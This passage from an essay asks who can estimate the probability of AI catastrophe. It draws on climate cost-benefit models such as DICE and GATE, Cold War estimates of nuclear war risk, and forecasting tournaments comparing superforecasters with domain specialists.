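The standard discount rate starts at 4.5% and falls to 3.4% by 2100. Lowering the rate from 5% to 1% makes the social cost of carbon 13 times as large. The carbon price rises less, partly because the model limits how fast the world can cut emissions. Tripling the damage multiplies the social cost by only about 2.5, because emissions then fall faster in the model and each further tonne does less harm in a cooler world.

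These settings also change the recommended policy. In the published version, the standard assumptions lead to warming of 2.6 °C by 2100. Keeping warming below 2 °C passes the cost–benefit test only with a discount rate of about 2% or with the larger damage estimate.

### Who answers for each part

Nordhaus and his co-author did not produce most of the inputs themselves.

| Part of DICE | Where it comes from |
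|---|---|
| Population | United Nations projections |
| Productivity growth | Economists who study long-run growth |
| Cost of cutting emissions | Detailed models of energy systems |
| Carbon in the air and warming | Climate scientists |
| Damage from warming | A review of published studies, a study of tipping points and the modellers' judgment |
| Discount rate | Market returns, with a choice about how much future generations count |

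A climate scientist can check the warming equations and a demographer can check the population figures, but it is harder to decide who should check how the parts connect. In DICE, damage depends only on the average surface temperature, so 3 °C of warming does the same harm whether it arrives over 50 years or 200. Someone who studies ice sheets knows that long-lasting warmth matters for sea level, and someone who studies ports knows that slow change is easier to adapt to. But the modellers chose this simplification, and only they are responsible for justifying it.

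The modellers also set part of the damage figure by their own judgment. Of the 3.1% loss at 3 °C, 1.6 points come from the review of studies and 1 point from the work on tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly. Barrage and Nordhaus add the remaining half a point to cover everything the studies leave out, and call it a judgmental adjustment. They also warn that the damage equation is not suited to warming above 4 °C.

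### The 1994 survey

Nordhaus had earlier interviewed 19 natural and social scientists about damages for *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), and found enormous differences between disciplines. Roughgarden and Schneider's *Climate Change Policy* (1999) lists the individual answers. Eighteen of the scientists gave usable estimates of how much world output would fall, and the table shows the average of their best guesses.

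| Group | Loss from 3 °C by 2090 | Loss from 6 °C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| All 18 | 3.6% | 10.4% |

The natural scientists expected almost nine times as much damage from 3 °C of warming as the mainstream economists did. When Roughgarden and Schneider put the natural scientists' estimates into DICE, the recommended carbon tax was about six times as high as in the original model. The result therefore depended heavily on which discipline supplied the damage estimates, which were only one part of the model.

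The sample was tiny, though. The natural scientists' averages match the answers of two people, who expected losses of 21% and 5% from 3 °C of warming. The environmental economists' averages match the answers of three people, one who expected 16.3% and two who expected less than 2%. The survey is good evidence that experts disagreed, but weak evidence of what natural scientists in general believed.

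It also doesn't show which side was right. A biologist may know what a warmer forest loses but not how easily people can replace it, while an economist may know the reverse. Part of the disagreement was about what to count. People who expected large damages tended to place more of them outside the market, in losses that measures of economic output don't record. Some of the gap might have closed if everyone had first agreed on what they were estimating, just as a panel on AI might disagree less if its members first agreed on what "takeover" means.

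The method used to combine such answers can exclude a whole discipline. In a later analysis, Nordhaus dropped the three highest and three lowest estimates before averaging. This is a standard way to limit the influence of extreme answers, but both natural scientists' estimates were among the three highest. Dropping the six estimates halves the average loss at 3 °C, from 3.6% to 1.8%.

### Pindyck's objection

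The economist Robert Pindyck thinks that integrated assessment models are close to useless for choosing a climate policy. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, argues that modellers can get almost any result they like by choosing the inputs. In the simplest case, the discount rate is:

discount rate = time preference + aversion to inequality × growth

Time preference is how much less a later generation's well-being counts, and aversion to inequality is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Nordhaus used 1.5% for time preference and 2 for aversion to inequality, so with growth of 2% a year the discount rate was 5.5%. The economist Nicholas Stern argued on ethical grounds for a time preference of about zero and used 1 for aversion to inequality, which gives a rate of 2%. Partly because of this difference, Nordhaus's social cost of carbon was about $20 or less,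 while Stern's was above $200. Pindyck says that each would have reached the other's conclusion if he had used the other's inputs.

A single figure for warming leaves out uncertainty even in the physics. A small error in estimating how strongly the climate's feedbacks amplify warming can cause a large error in the predicted temperature. Total warming equals the warming without feedbacks divided by (1 − *f*), where *f* measures the strength of the feedbacks. Raising *f* from 0.6 to 0.7 increases warming by a third, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it.

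Pindyck criticises the damage function most harshly, saying that modellers made it up. He gives an example of circular support. Nordhaus noted that his figures agreed with a range published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. But the panel had taken that range from a survey of several integrated assessment models.

Pindyck also argues that the models cannot help with the outcomes that matter most. Modellers choose damage functions that give plausible losses at 2 or 3 °C of warming, and nothing justifies using the same curve at 7 °C. A small chance of economic catastrophe could account for most of the social cost of carbon, so a precise estimate of that cost gives a false impression of knowledge. He would rather ask economists and climate scientists for rough probabilities of catastrophic losses, and look for figures they all find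 plausible. Analysts took this approach to the risk of nuclear war.

He compares cutting emissions to insuring a house, which can make sense even when the owner does not know the exact chance of a fire, so he does not conclude that governments should wait.

### The modellers' replies

Barrage and Nordhaus accept that DICE is highly simplified, but reply that nobody builds a model to copy the world exactly. A simple model can show clearly what people give up now and gain later, and it keeps the assumptions consistent. Someone combining separate forecasts might pair an economist's rapid growth with an engineer's low emissions, without noticing that the engineer had assumed slow growth. In DICE, the same growth produces the emissions, the income that pays for cutting them and the output that warming damages.

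The equations are also public, so critics can change them. Roughgarden and Schneider replaced one equation and kept the rest to show what the natural scientists' estimates implied.

Barrage and Nordhaus add that their estimate of the social cost of carbon is close to those from other recent models when all use the same discount rate. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because modellers draw on many of the same damage studies and can repeat those studies' errors.

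Some parts of the model do have a track record. For 2015, the 1992 version projected 399 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air and 1.17 °C of warming. The 2023 version's figures for that year are 402 parts per million and 1.15 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus call the history of output projections "a complete disaster", although much of the error comes from a change in how they compare countries' incomes. These comparisons don't test the damage function, because the world has not yet warmed by 3 °C.

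As a compromise, Howard and Sylvan (2016) propose keeping the models but asking many experts to estimate the most uncertain inputs. This makes the result depend less on one modeller's opinion. But they invited only people who had published on climate change in leading economics journals, and the 1994 survey suggests that the choice of discipline can matter as much as the number of experts.

### How damage estimates have moved

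Estimates of damage have risen substantially since the first version of DICE. Nordhaus began with a loss of 0.25% of US output at 3 °C, raised it to 1% to allow for omissions, and then to 1.33% for the whole world. DICE-2023 uses a figure more than twice as high. Barrage and Nordhaus also tested a higher alternative of 9%, based on another review of the literature.

Economists who specialise in climate change have also become more worried. In a 2015 survey using Nordhaus's scenario, they expected a loss of roughly 10%, much closer to the natural scientists' 13% than to the mainstream economists' 1.5%, according to Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed*. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) later invited 2,169 economists to take a similar survey, and the 738 who did again estimated much higher damages than older work had. They widely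 agreed that the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century would probably justify the costs. Selection may explain part of this concern, as it may for AI safety researchers.

Estimates of the social cost of carbon have risen too. Running the 1992 version of DICE gives $18 a tonne, compared with $66 in the published 2023 version. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* puts it at $185, using a 2% discount rate, when the US government's figure was $51.

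Critics think the estimates are still far too low. The economist Steve Keen, in an article that Willer (2023) submitted to Oregon's legislature, traces the problem to 1991, when Nordhaus judged that climate change would barely affect the sectors that produce about 87% of US output, including manufacturing, mining and finance. Keen objects that this treats nearly everything indoors or underground as safe. He also criticises studies that compare hot and cold regions today, because a difference between Florida and North Dakota is weak evidence of what happens when the whole planet warms. This is a sound objection to extrapolating from such studies, but it doesn't by itself show how much larger the true damage is. Barrage and Nordhaus concede that the studies they reviewed generally omit extreme events, social unrest and the loss of species.

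Some researchers avoid the damage function. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* uses a modified DICE to find the cheapest way to stay within a temperature limit that the user chooses. The user then needs a reason for the limit, which usually involves some view of the damage.

### GATE and the automation of work

The research group Epoch AI has applied the same approach to AI. *GATE* (2025) presents a model with three modules:

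- The AI development module turns investment in chips, data centres and research into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
- The automation module turns effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them.
- The macroeconomic module turns automation into output, which people consume or invest, including in more AI.

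This loop is like the one in DICE, except that growth can feed on itself. Users set the assumptions, such as how much computing it takes to automate all work, and the model projects growth, investment, consumption and automation over time. Optional features account for both uncertainty about AI progress and the tendency to spend too little on research that benefits everyone.

The link between computer science and economics is again the most speculative part. Nobody knows how much computing full automation would take, or whether computing is the right measure. *GATE* acknowledges that the model leaves out the supply and quality of data, new kinds of work that may appear, and productivity growth from anything other than AI. The model also assumes that displaced workers either all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the labour force for good.

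Other omissions matter more for AI catastrophe. The model has no rival states and no AI systems with goals of their own, so it cannot represent the kind of failure Carlsmith describes. A single benevolent planner chooses how much to invest for the good of a typical household. DICE has a similar planner, and its main policy scenarios assume that every country adopts the same carbon price, which Barrage and Nordhaus call highly optimistic. That assumption makes climate policy look cheaper than it is. Assuming similar coordination in a model of AI risk would leave out much of the danger, because Carlsmith's fourth premise is largely about what happens when nobody can coordinate.

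### Adding a probability of catastrophe

Someone could extend a model like GATE to include catastrophe. The simplest way is to give each year a hazard, *h*, which is the chance of catastrophe in that year if none has happened before. By the chain rule, the total over *n* years is:

P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ)

The hazard could depend on how capable AI is, how much of the economy it runs and how much people spend on safety. Such a model would handle dependence between domains better than six separate specialists can. Researchers could run it thousands of times with a different pace of AI progress each time. Every module in a given run would use the same pace, so fast progress would affect both safety research and government responses.

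Running a model many times with varied inputs can also change the result. Roughgarden and Schneider ran DICE a thousand times with damages drawn from the 1994 survey. The optimal tax in the original model was about $5 per tonne of carbon in 1995, while the average over the thousand runs was $40. Only about a third of the difference came from the higher average damage in the survey. The rest arose because very bad cases raise the tax by more than good cases lower it, an effect that would not appear in a single run using everyone's best guess.

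But the hazard, like the damage function, would have to be extrapolated beyond the evidence, and there would be even less evidence to start from. Suppose researchers learned that the hazard is 0.01% a year when AI does 30% of all work. If it grows with the square of AI's share, it reaches 0.11% a year when AI does everything, and 50 years at that level give a 5% chance of catastrophe. If it grows with the fourth power, it reaches 1.2% a year and the chance is 46%. Both curves fit the one known point, and there is no evidence to choose between them. In practice, researchers would not have even that one measurement, whereas climate economists can at least study crops and deaths in hot years.

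The model's total would therefore mostly reflect its builder's opinion about the hazard. The model could still help compare slower investment with more safety spending if the best option stayed the same under very different assumptions, as it did in RAND's basing study.

Whoever built the model would also gain a kind of expertise that specialists lack. Nordhaus knows better than almost anyone how a change in the discount rate affects saving, emissions and temperature, and through them the carbon price. That does not make him an authority on what the rate should be, and Pindyck thinks economists have little to say about whether it is wrong to value future generations less. Someone who built a model of AI catastrophe would similarly understand how its parts connect, but would still have to ask safety researchers how hard alignment is and political scientists how governments behave, and would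 have no expert to ask about the hazard curve.

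## Who could estimate the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War

Nuclear war is a closer precedent for AI catastrophe than climate change is. During the Cold War, nobody had seen a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. The probability of such a war depended on engineering, military planning, politics and psychology. People in several professions claimed to understand the danger, and some gave numerical estimates.

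### What each profession knew

Weapons physicists and engineers knew what a bomb would do and how likely it was to go off by accident. In 1957, engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, worked out an acceptable risk of accidental detonation. According to Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, they assumed that such accidents could kill about as many Americans a year as natural disasters did. But weapons physicists and engineers had no special knowledge of whether a government would start a war on purpose.

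RAND's strategists knew how the vulnerability of bombers and missiles affected each side's temptation to strike first. American leaders and analysts worried most about a massive surprise attack. But records released since then suggest that accidents, false alarms and misunderstandings were more likely to lead to nuclear war than a deliberate decision to start one, as the defence analyst James Scouras explains in *Framing the Questions*.

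Military commanders knew the war plans and how ready their forces were, and intelligence officers knew most about the other side's forces. Even together, they could miss a decisive fact. In October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended air strikes followed by an invasion. According to Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, American decision-makers didn't know that Soviet troops on the island also had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion. The presence of these weapons became public only in 1992.

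Diplomats knew the other side's leaders and what they feared. George Kennan, a former ambassador to Moscow, compared the arms race to lemmings heading for the sea. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1982) quoted him in a lecture and asked why people behave this way. Psychologists also knew something about how leaders think under pressure. On the first day of the Cuban crisis, President Kennedy said it would be dangerous for the United States to put missiles in Turkey. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, reminded him that it already had. But knowing that leaders make such mistakes doesn't show how often crises will occur.

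Political scientists studied deterrence, the use of threats to prevent an attack, but they disagreed about how well it worked. Kenneth Waltz argued that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war almost zero. Scott Sagan replied that war could still start through accidents, false alarms or unintended escalation (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018, *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*).

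### What 45 years without a nuclear war show

*War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)* (2022), an unofficial compilation, lists several American estimates of the annual chance of nuclear war. The last column shows the chance of going 45 years without one if the estimate were right in every year.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of nuclear war per year | Chance of 45 years without one |
|---|---|---|
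| RAND, 1953 | 10% | 1% |
| RAND, early 1960s | 1% | 64% |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1970 (median) | 0.5% | 80% |
| Office of Civil Defense, 1970 (mean) | 2% | 40% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency, 1983 | 0.1% or less | 96% or more |

The highest estimate is a hundred times the lowest. The danger may have fallen over those thirty years, or people may have got used to it.

It is tempting to conclude from the lack of a nuclear war that the lowest estimate was right. With a yearly risk of *h*, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which gives the figures in the table. To see how strongly the peace supports 0.1% over 2%, divide the probability of 45 peaceful years on one estimate by their probability on the other. This is called the likelihood ratio:

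0.956 / 0.403 ≈ 2.4

Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should end up about 70% confident in the lower one. This is weak evidence for such an important question. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 would take about 156 years of peace.

The evidence is much stronger against very high estimates. The Cold War was about 110 times more likely to pass without nuclear war if the risk was 0.1% a year than if it was 10%, so 10% was almost certainly too high for the period as a whole. It could still have been right for the early 1950s, since the chance of ten years without nuclear war at that level is 35%. In 2007, the physicist Richard Garwin gave a similarly high estimate of 10–20% a year for a terrorist nuclear attack on an American or European city. If he was right, the chance of no such attack in the following 19 years was between about 1% and 14%.

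### The odds in the Cuban missile crisis

The risk of nuclear war varied from year to year, and the American officials who handled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 disagreed about how high it had been then. Kennedy later told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that the odds of the Soviet Union going to war had seemed to him between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, looked back 26 years later and put the chance of nuclear war at no more than one in a hundred. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, recalled thinking there was no real risk of a nuclear exchange, while Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, remembered thinking he might not live out the week.

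Kennedy's estimate was for war, not specifically nuclear war, which may explain part of his disagreement with Bundy. But the gap between their estimates makes a large difference to the annual risk. *War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)* spreads a one-in-three chance over the 38 years from 1953 to 1991 and gets about 1% a year, even if the rest of the period was safe. Spreading Bundy's figure the same way gives about 0.03% a year.

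Harvard Gazette (2007) reports that historians put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. Kennedy gave the same range, so they may be repeating his judgment. Historians also disagree about whether luck or skilled statecraft ended the crisis.

Later discoveries have not settled the matter. According to a Russian account that emerged in 2002, a Soviet submarine captain under attack from American ships ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of using it. Hellman thinks 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of launch, since one of the two officers wanted to use the weapon. Counting officers is a crude method, and Baum and colleagues point to other accounts in which the submarine never came close to launching.

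### Accidents, fire and nuclear winter

Some of the most important considerations came from questions that strategists tended not to ask. Scott Sagan was a nuclear specialist, but he drew on the study of organisations and accidents. During the Cuban crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. Because of the alert, they carried nuclear missiles instead of their usual ones. Sagan points out, in a passage that Hellman quotes, that the only remaining control over those weapons was each pilot's discipline. Anyone who thought of the United States as a single rational decision-maker would have missed this danger.

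War planners also neglected fire. In *Whole World on Fire*, Eden says that the fires started by modern nuclear weapons often do far more damage than the blast. She traces the neglect to the US Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing, which led its analysts to get very good at predicting blast damage but not fire damage. According to Eden, experts outside the military reinforced this imbalance, so consulting more of them might not have revealed the omission. In a hostile review, Zimmerman accuses Eden of relying on a conspiracy to explain the omission. But her explanation doesn't need one, because people can neglect something for decades just because they don't routinely measure it.

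Fires could also cause a nuclear winter. In 1983, atmospheric and planetary scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cool much of the earth. Some of them had studied dust storms on Mars. A weapons physicist who calculated only blast and radiation would have had no reason to consider the smoke. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, thinks a nuclear winter could kill more people than the weapons' direct effects, although its severity remains very uncertain.

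Fire and nuclear winter affect how many people a war would kill more than how likely it is to start. But the probability of a catastrophe depends on both. In the 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks, specialists gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would cause a catastrophe by 2100, twice the superforecasters' 4%. For human extinction, the specialists' 0.55% was more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Uncertainty about nuclear winter was a major reason for disagreement about extinction, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*

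### Building the estimate from parts

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, recalls searching the literature and consulting specialists without finding any study that estimated how often deterrence would fail. He therefore made his own estimate in 2008, considering only crises over Cuba. *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (Hellman, 2012) divides the route to full-scale war into four steps: an event that could start a crisis, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and escalation to full-scale war.

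He counted three possible starting events in 50 years, or 6% a year. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) gives his figures for the next two steps: a one-in-three chance that such an event leads to a major crisis, and a 10–50% chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying them gives:

6% × ⅓ × 10% = 0.2% a year

6% × ⅓ × 50% = 1% a year

Hellman defends this approach with the example of the Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until a burst tyre led to a crash in 2000. Its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. Anyone who studied these partial failures could have seen the danger before the crash. Similarly, near misses can provide more information about the risk of nuclear war than a count of peaceful years. But they are harder to measure than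 punctured tanks, because people still disagree about how close the Cuban crisis came to war.

In his later chapter, Hellman uses a simpler argument to estimate the risk at about 1% a year. He thinks 10% is too high because the world had survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence. A risk of 0.1% would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before war became likely, which he thinks is too optimistic. At the historical rate, there would be about fifteen events like the Cuban missile crisis in that time, and he expects at least one of them to lead to nuclear war.

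The second half of this argument depends on whether Kennedy or Bundy was right, which Hellman's arithmetic doesn't show. If each crisis has a one-in-three chance of causing a nuclear war, at least one of the fifteen is almost certain to cause one. If each has a one-in-a-hundred chance, the probability is only 14%, and the yearly risk from such crises is about 0.015%, well below Hellman's lower limit.

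Baum and colleagues tried to cover every route to nuclear war, not only crises like the one over Cuba. Their model has 14 scenarios, some in which a state deliberately strikes first and others in which it wrongly believes it is already under attack. They also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war. To turn these into a probability, they would have needed to know how close each incident came, but specialists disagree. Some think many incidents came quite close, while others think none has since 1945. Baum and colleagues gave no probability because it would have required too much guesswork.

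### Newer estimates from specialists and forecasters

Specialists still disagree. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, while a sample of the American public gave 10%. In a 1997 survey, part of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, 11 nuclear experts gave a median of 29% for the use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, and 23 non-experts gave 30%.

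People can disagree far more when they estimate the steps of a particular crisis. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops for nuclear specialists, country specialists, forecasters and others. Each participant read about imaginary crises that had killed 25 people and estimated the chance of escalation from one stage to the next, up to a nuclear attack on a US state. For one crisis involving China, the highest estimate of the chance of an attack was about 10²⁰ times the lowest. If that crisis happened once a second, the expected wait for an attack would be about 11 seconds by one participant's estimates and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Participants' fields did not predict whether they gave high or low estimates.

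### Expertise on the total or on what changes it

On one reading of this history, nobody was an expert on the probability of nuclear war. Scouras argues that probably no single person is an expert on all the factors that matter. By Ballantyne's definition, an expert also needs enough of the relevant evidence, and in 1962 neither government had all the important facts about the other's weapons. Nobody could have shown that any estimate was close to the truth, although one may have been.

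Some people may have been experts on what would raise or lower the probability of nuclear war. An engineer could know that a better lock made an unauthorised launch less likely, without knowing how likely it had been before. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war and concluded that comparing the risks of different options may be more useful to decision-makers than estimating the overall risk.

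The newer surveys give this reading some support. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, experts put the risk at five times the superforecasters' figure, but the two groups nearly agreed about the effect of six policies, including a secure communications network for leaders. The median expert thought all six together would cut the risk by 50%, and the median superforecaster said 42%. Participants in the three Carnegie workshops also gave fairly similar rankings of the steps where a small reduction in probability would do most to prevent an attack on a US state. Part of that agreement is mathematically expected, because the later steps lie on many of the routes to such an attack. When the organisers asked for practical ways to make those steps less likely, participants often struggled to think of any.

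Judging whether a policy lowers the risk of nuclear war can also require knowing how large each part of that risk is. Keeping nuclear forces on high alert may deter a deliberate attack but make an accidental launch more likely. Suppose it halves the first risk and triples the second. If the risks start at 0.5% and 0.1% a year, high alert lowers the total from 0.6% to 0.55%. If both start at 0.2%, it raises the total from 0.4% to 0.7%. An expert on deterrence and an expert on accidents could each be right about how high alert changes the risk they study without anyone knowing whether it lowers the total.

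The second reading therefore seems right for measures that reduce one danger without increasing another, and the first seems right for the total risk. The same is probably true of AI. If a safeguard makes one company's systems safer but lets careless competitors overtake that company, a safety researcher also needs to know how large each effect is.

For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had enough weapons to devastate each other, so each year without a nuclear war was at least weak evidence about the risk. In most years without an AI catastrophe, AI systems could not have caused one, so those years are even weaker evidence about the risk from future systems. But researchers can put an AI system through the same test thousands of times, while nobody could rerun the Cuban missile crisis.

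## Generalists and specialists compared in forecasting tests

Researchers have scored many forecasts since the 1980s, although nobody can score a forecast of AI catastrophe. The results are evidence about whether a generalist with a good forecasting record might estimate the probability of catastrophe better than any specialist.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

In the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to give probabilities for future events. By 2003, 284 of them had made more than 80,000 forecasts, as he reports in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most questions were about whether something, such as a country's economic growth, would rise, fall or stay about the same.

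The experts did little better, if at all, than someone who gives each answer a one-in-three chance, and simple statistical rules that extended past trends beat them. Knowledge of the subject improved forecasts only up to about the level of a well-informed reader. Experts forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as experts from other fields who followed the news, and both groups did better than undergraduates who had read a short briefing.

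The experts' style of thinking made more difference. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and expect exceptions. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own field, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their big idea.

This is encouraging for integrative generalists, who tend to be foxes. But foxes also did worse than the statistical rules. The study didn't compare specialists with people who had a proven forecasting record, because nobody had identified such people yet. In Leech and Yagudin's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review for the consultancy Arb Research, Yagudin sets the study aside for this reason.

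### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. If it rains on seven out of ten such days, the average is:

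0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Always answering 50% gives 0.25. Answering 90% on the same days also gives 0.25, so overconfidence cancels the benefit of knowing that rain is likely.

The score is not much use for very unlikely events. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001. That difference would be too small to notice among the scores for ordinary questions, even though the first forecast is five times the second.

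### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, a US intelligence research agency began a four-year tournament in which five teams forecast world events. Tetlock helped to lead one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year the project gave the most accurate 2% the title "superforecaster" and put them to work together in small groups. They became more accurate the next year. If they had only been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average, so at least part of their success was skill.

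Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that the project was 35–72% more accurate than the other four teams. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that now sells superforecasters' services.

In a study of 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the project's best method of combining forecasts was 34.7% more accurate than a prediction market for intelligence analysts. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. The study is the source of a more famous claim, that superforecasters beat analysts with access to secret information by about 30%. It did not measure that, because the method used forecasts from ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler confirm that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

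The method gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. The second step makes sense when people have different evidence. If five forecasters each say 70% for different reasons, the reasons together support a higher figure. When the project's volunteers used a prediction market, as the analysts did, the two groups were about equally accurate, so much of the volunteers' famous advantage over the analysts came from how the project combined the forecasts.

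Leech and Yagudin are 99% confident that top forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models, but they found few studies that compare forecasters with specialists. In the best of these, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. Leech and Yagudin gave a 40% chance that in a technical subject such as machine learning, specialists who practise forecasting would do better than generalists.

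Even the intelligence analysts may not have been forecasting within their specialties. They chose which questions to answer, and one commenter on the review points out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared the two groups on AI catastrophe itself. It had 169 participants, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports: 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate change and disease, and 89 superforecasters. They forecast alone at first, then in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and the organisers rewarded them for persuasive arguments. The tournament's full report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), gives these medians:

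| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Any cause leads to human extinction | 1% | 6% |

Four months of discussion barely changed either side's view. To explain this, Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, rather than weighing it impartially, when they don't expect events to prove them wrong soon. Participants who were most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

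That pattern fits the explanation, but someone who expects AI to be dangerous only when it is far more capable would also give extreme long-range forecasts and ordinary short-range ones. The explanation also applies to the superforecasters, who were just as safe from being proved wrong about 2100.

### Scoring the first 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

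The two groups had similar overall scores but differed greatly on AI. On four questions about how well AI would do on tests, it did much better than either group expected.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
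| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the two averages would get 0.82 and 0.57, where lower is better. The specialists did better than the generalists, but both groups did far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

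The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the specialists 600,000. The specialists expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. The AI specialists may have forecast better because they understood AI better, or because they were optimistic about technology in general and that optimism turned out to be justified for AI.

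Combining forecasts again mattered more than who made them. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a difference several times the gap between the groups. But even the median did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Such rules did well partly because many questions were about slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen, but an unprecedented catastrophe has no trend for them to extend.

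The institute also found that participants' accuracy on short-run questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of existential risk. Short-run skill may have nothing to do with judgment about the long run, or the 38 questions, many of them related, may not measure skill well. If luck explained most of the difference between participants' scores, the correlations would be close to zero even if the truly skilful participants agreed about the risk. Either way, the scores so far can't show whose estimate of AI catastrophe to trust.

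### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing panel on AI, known as LEAP, with more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts is disagreement between them, and the rest is each expert's own uncertainty.

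Profession explains very little of the disagreement. In the first three waves of questions, the institute compared the professions in pairs and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 20. Economists' forecasts were therefore similar to those of computer scientists, although people often describe economists as sceptics about AI.

The agreement between professions' medians makes it harder to settle the question by choosing the right discipline, but it doesn't show that specialist knowledge is useless. Economists who join a panel on AI probably follow the subject closely, and may read the same articles as the computer scientists. The agreement also doesn't show which individuals are accurate.

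The superforecasters have changed their minds more than the experts. LEAP asked both groups in the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity scores 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Both groups now give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

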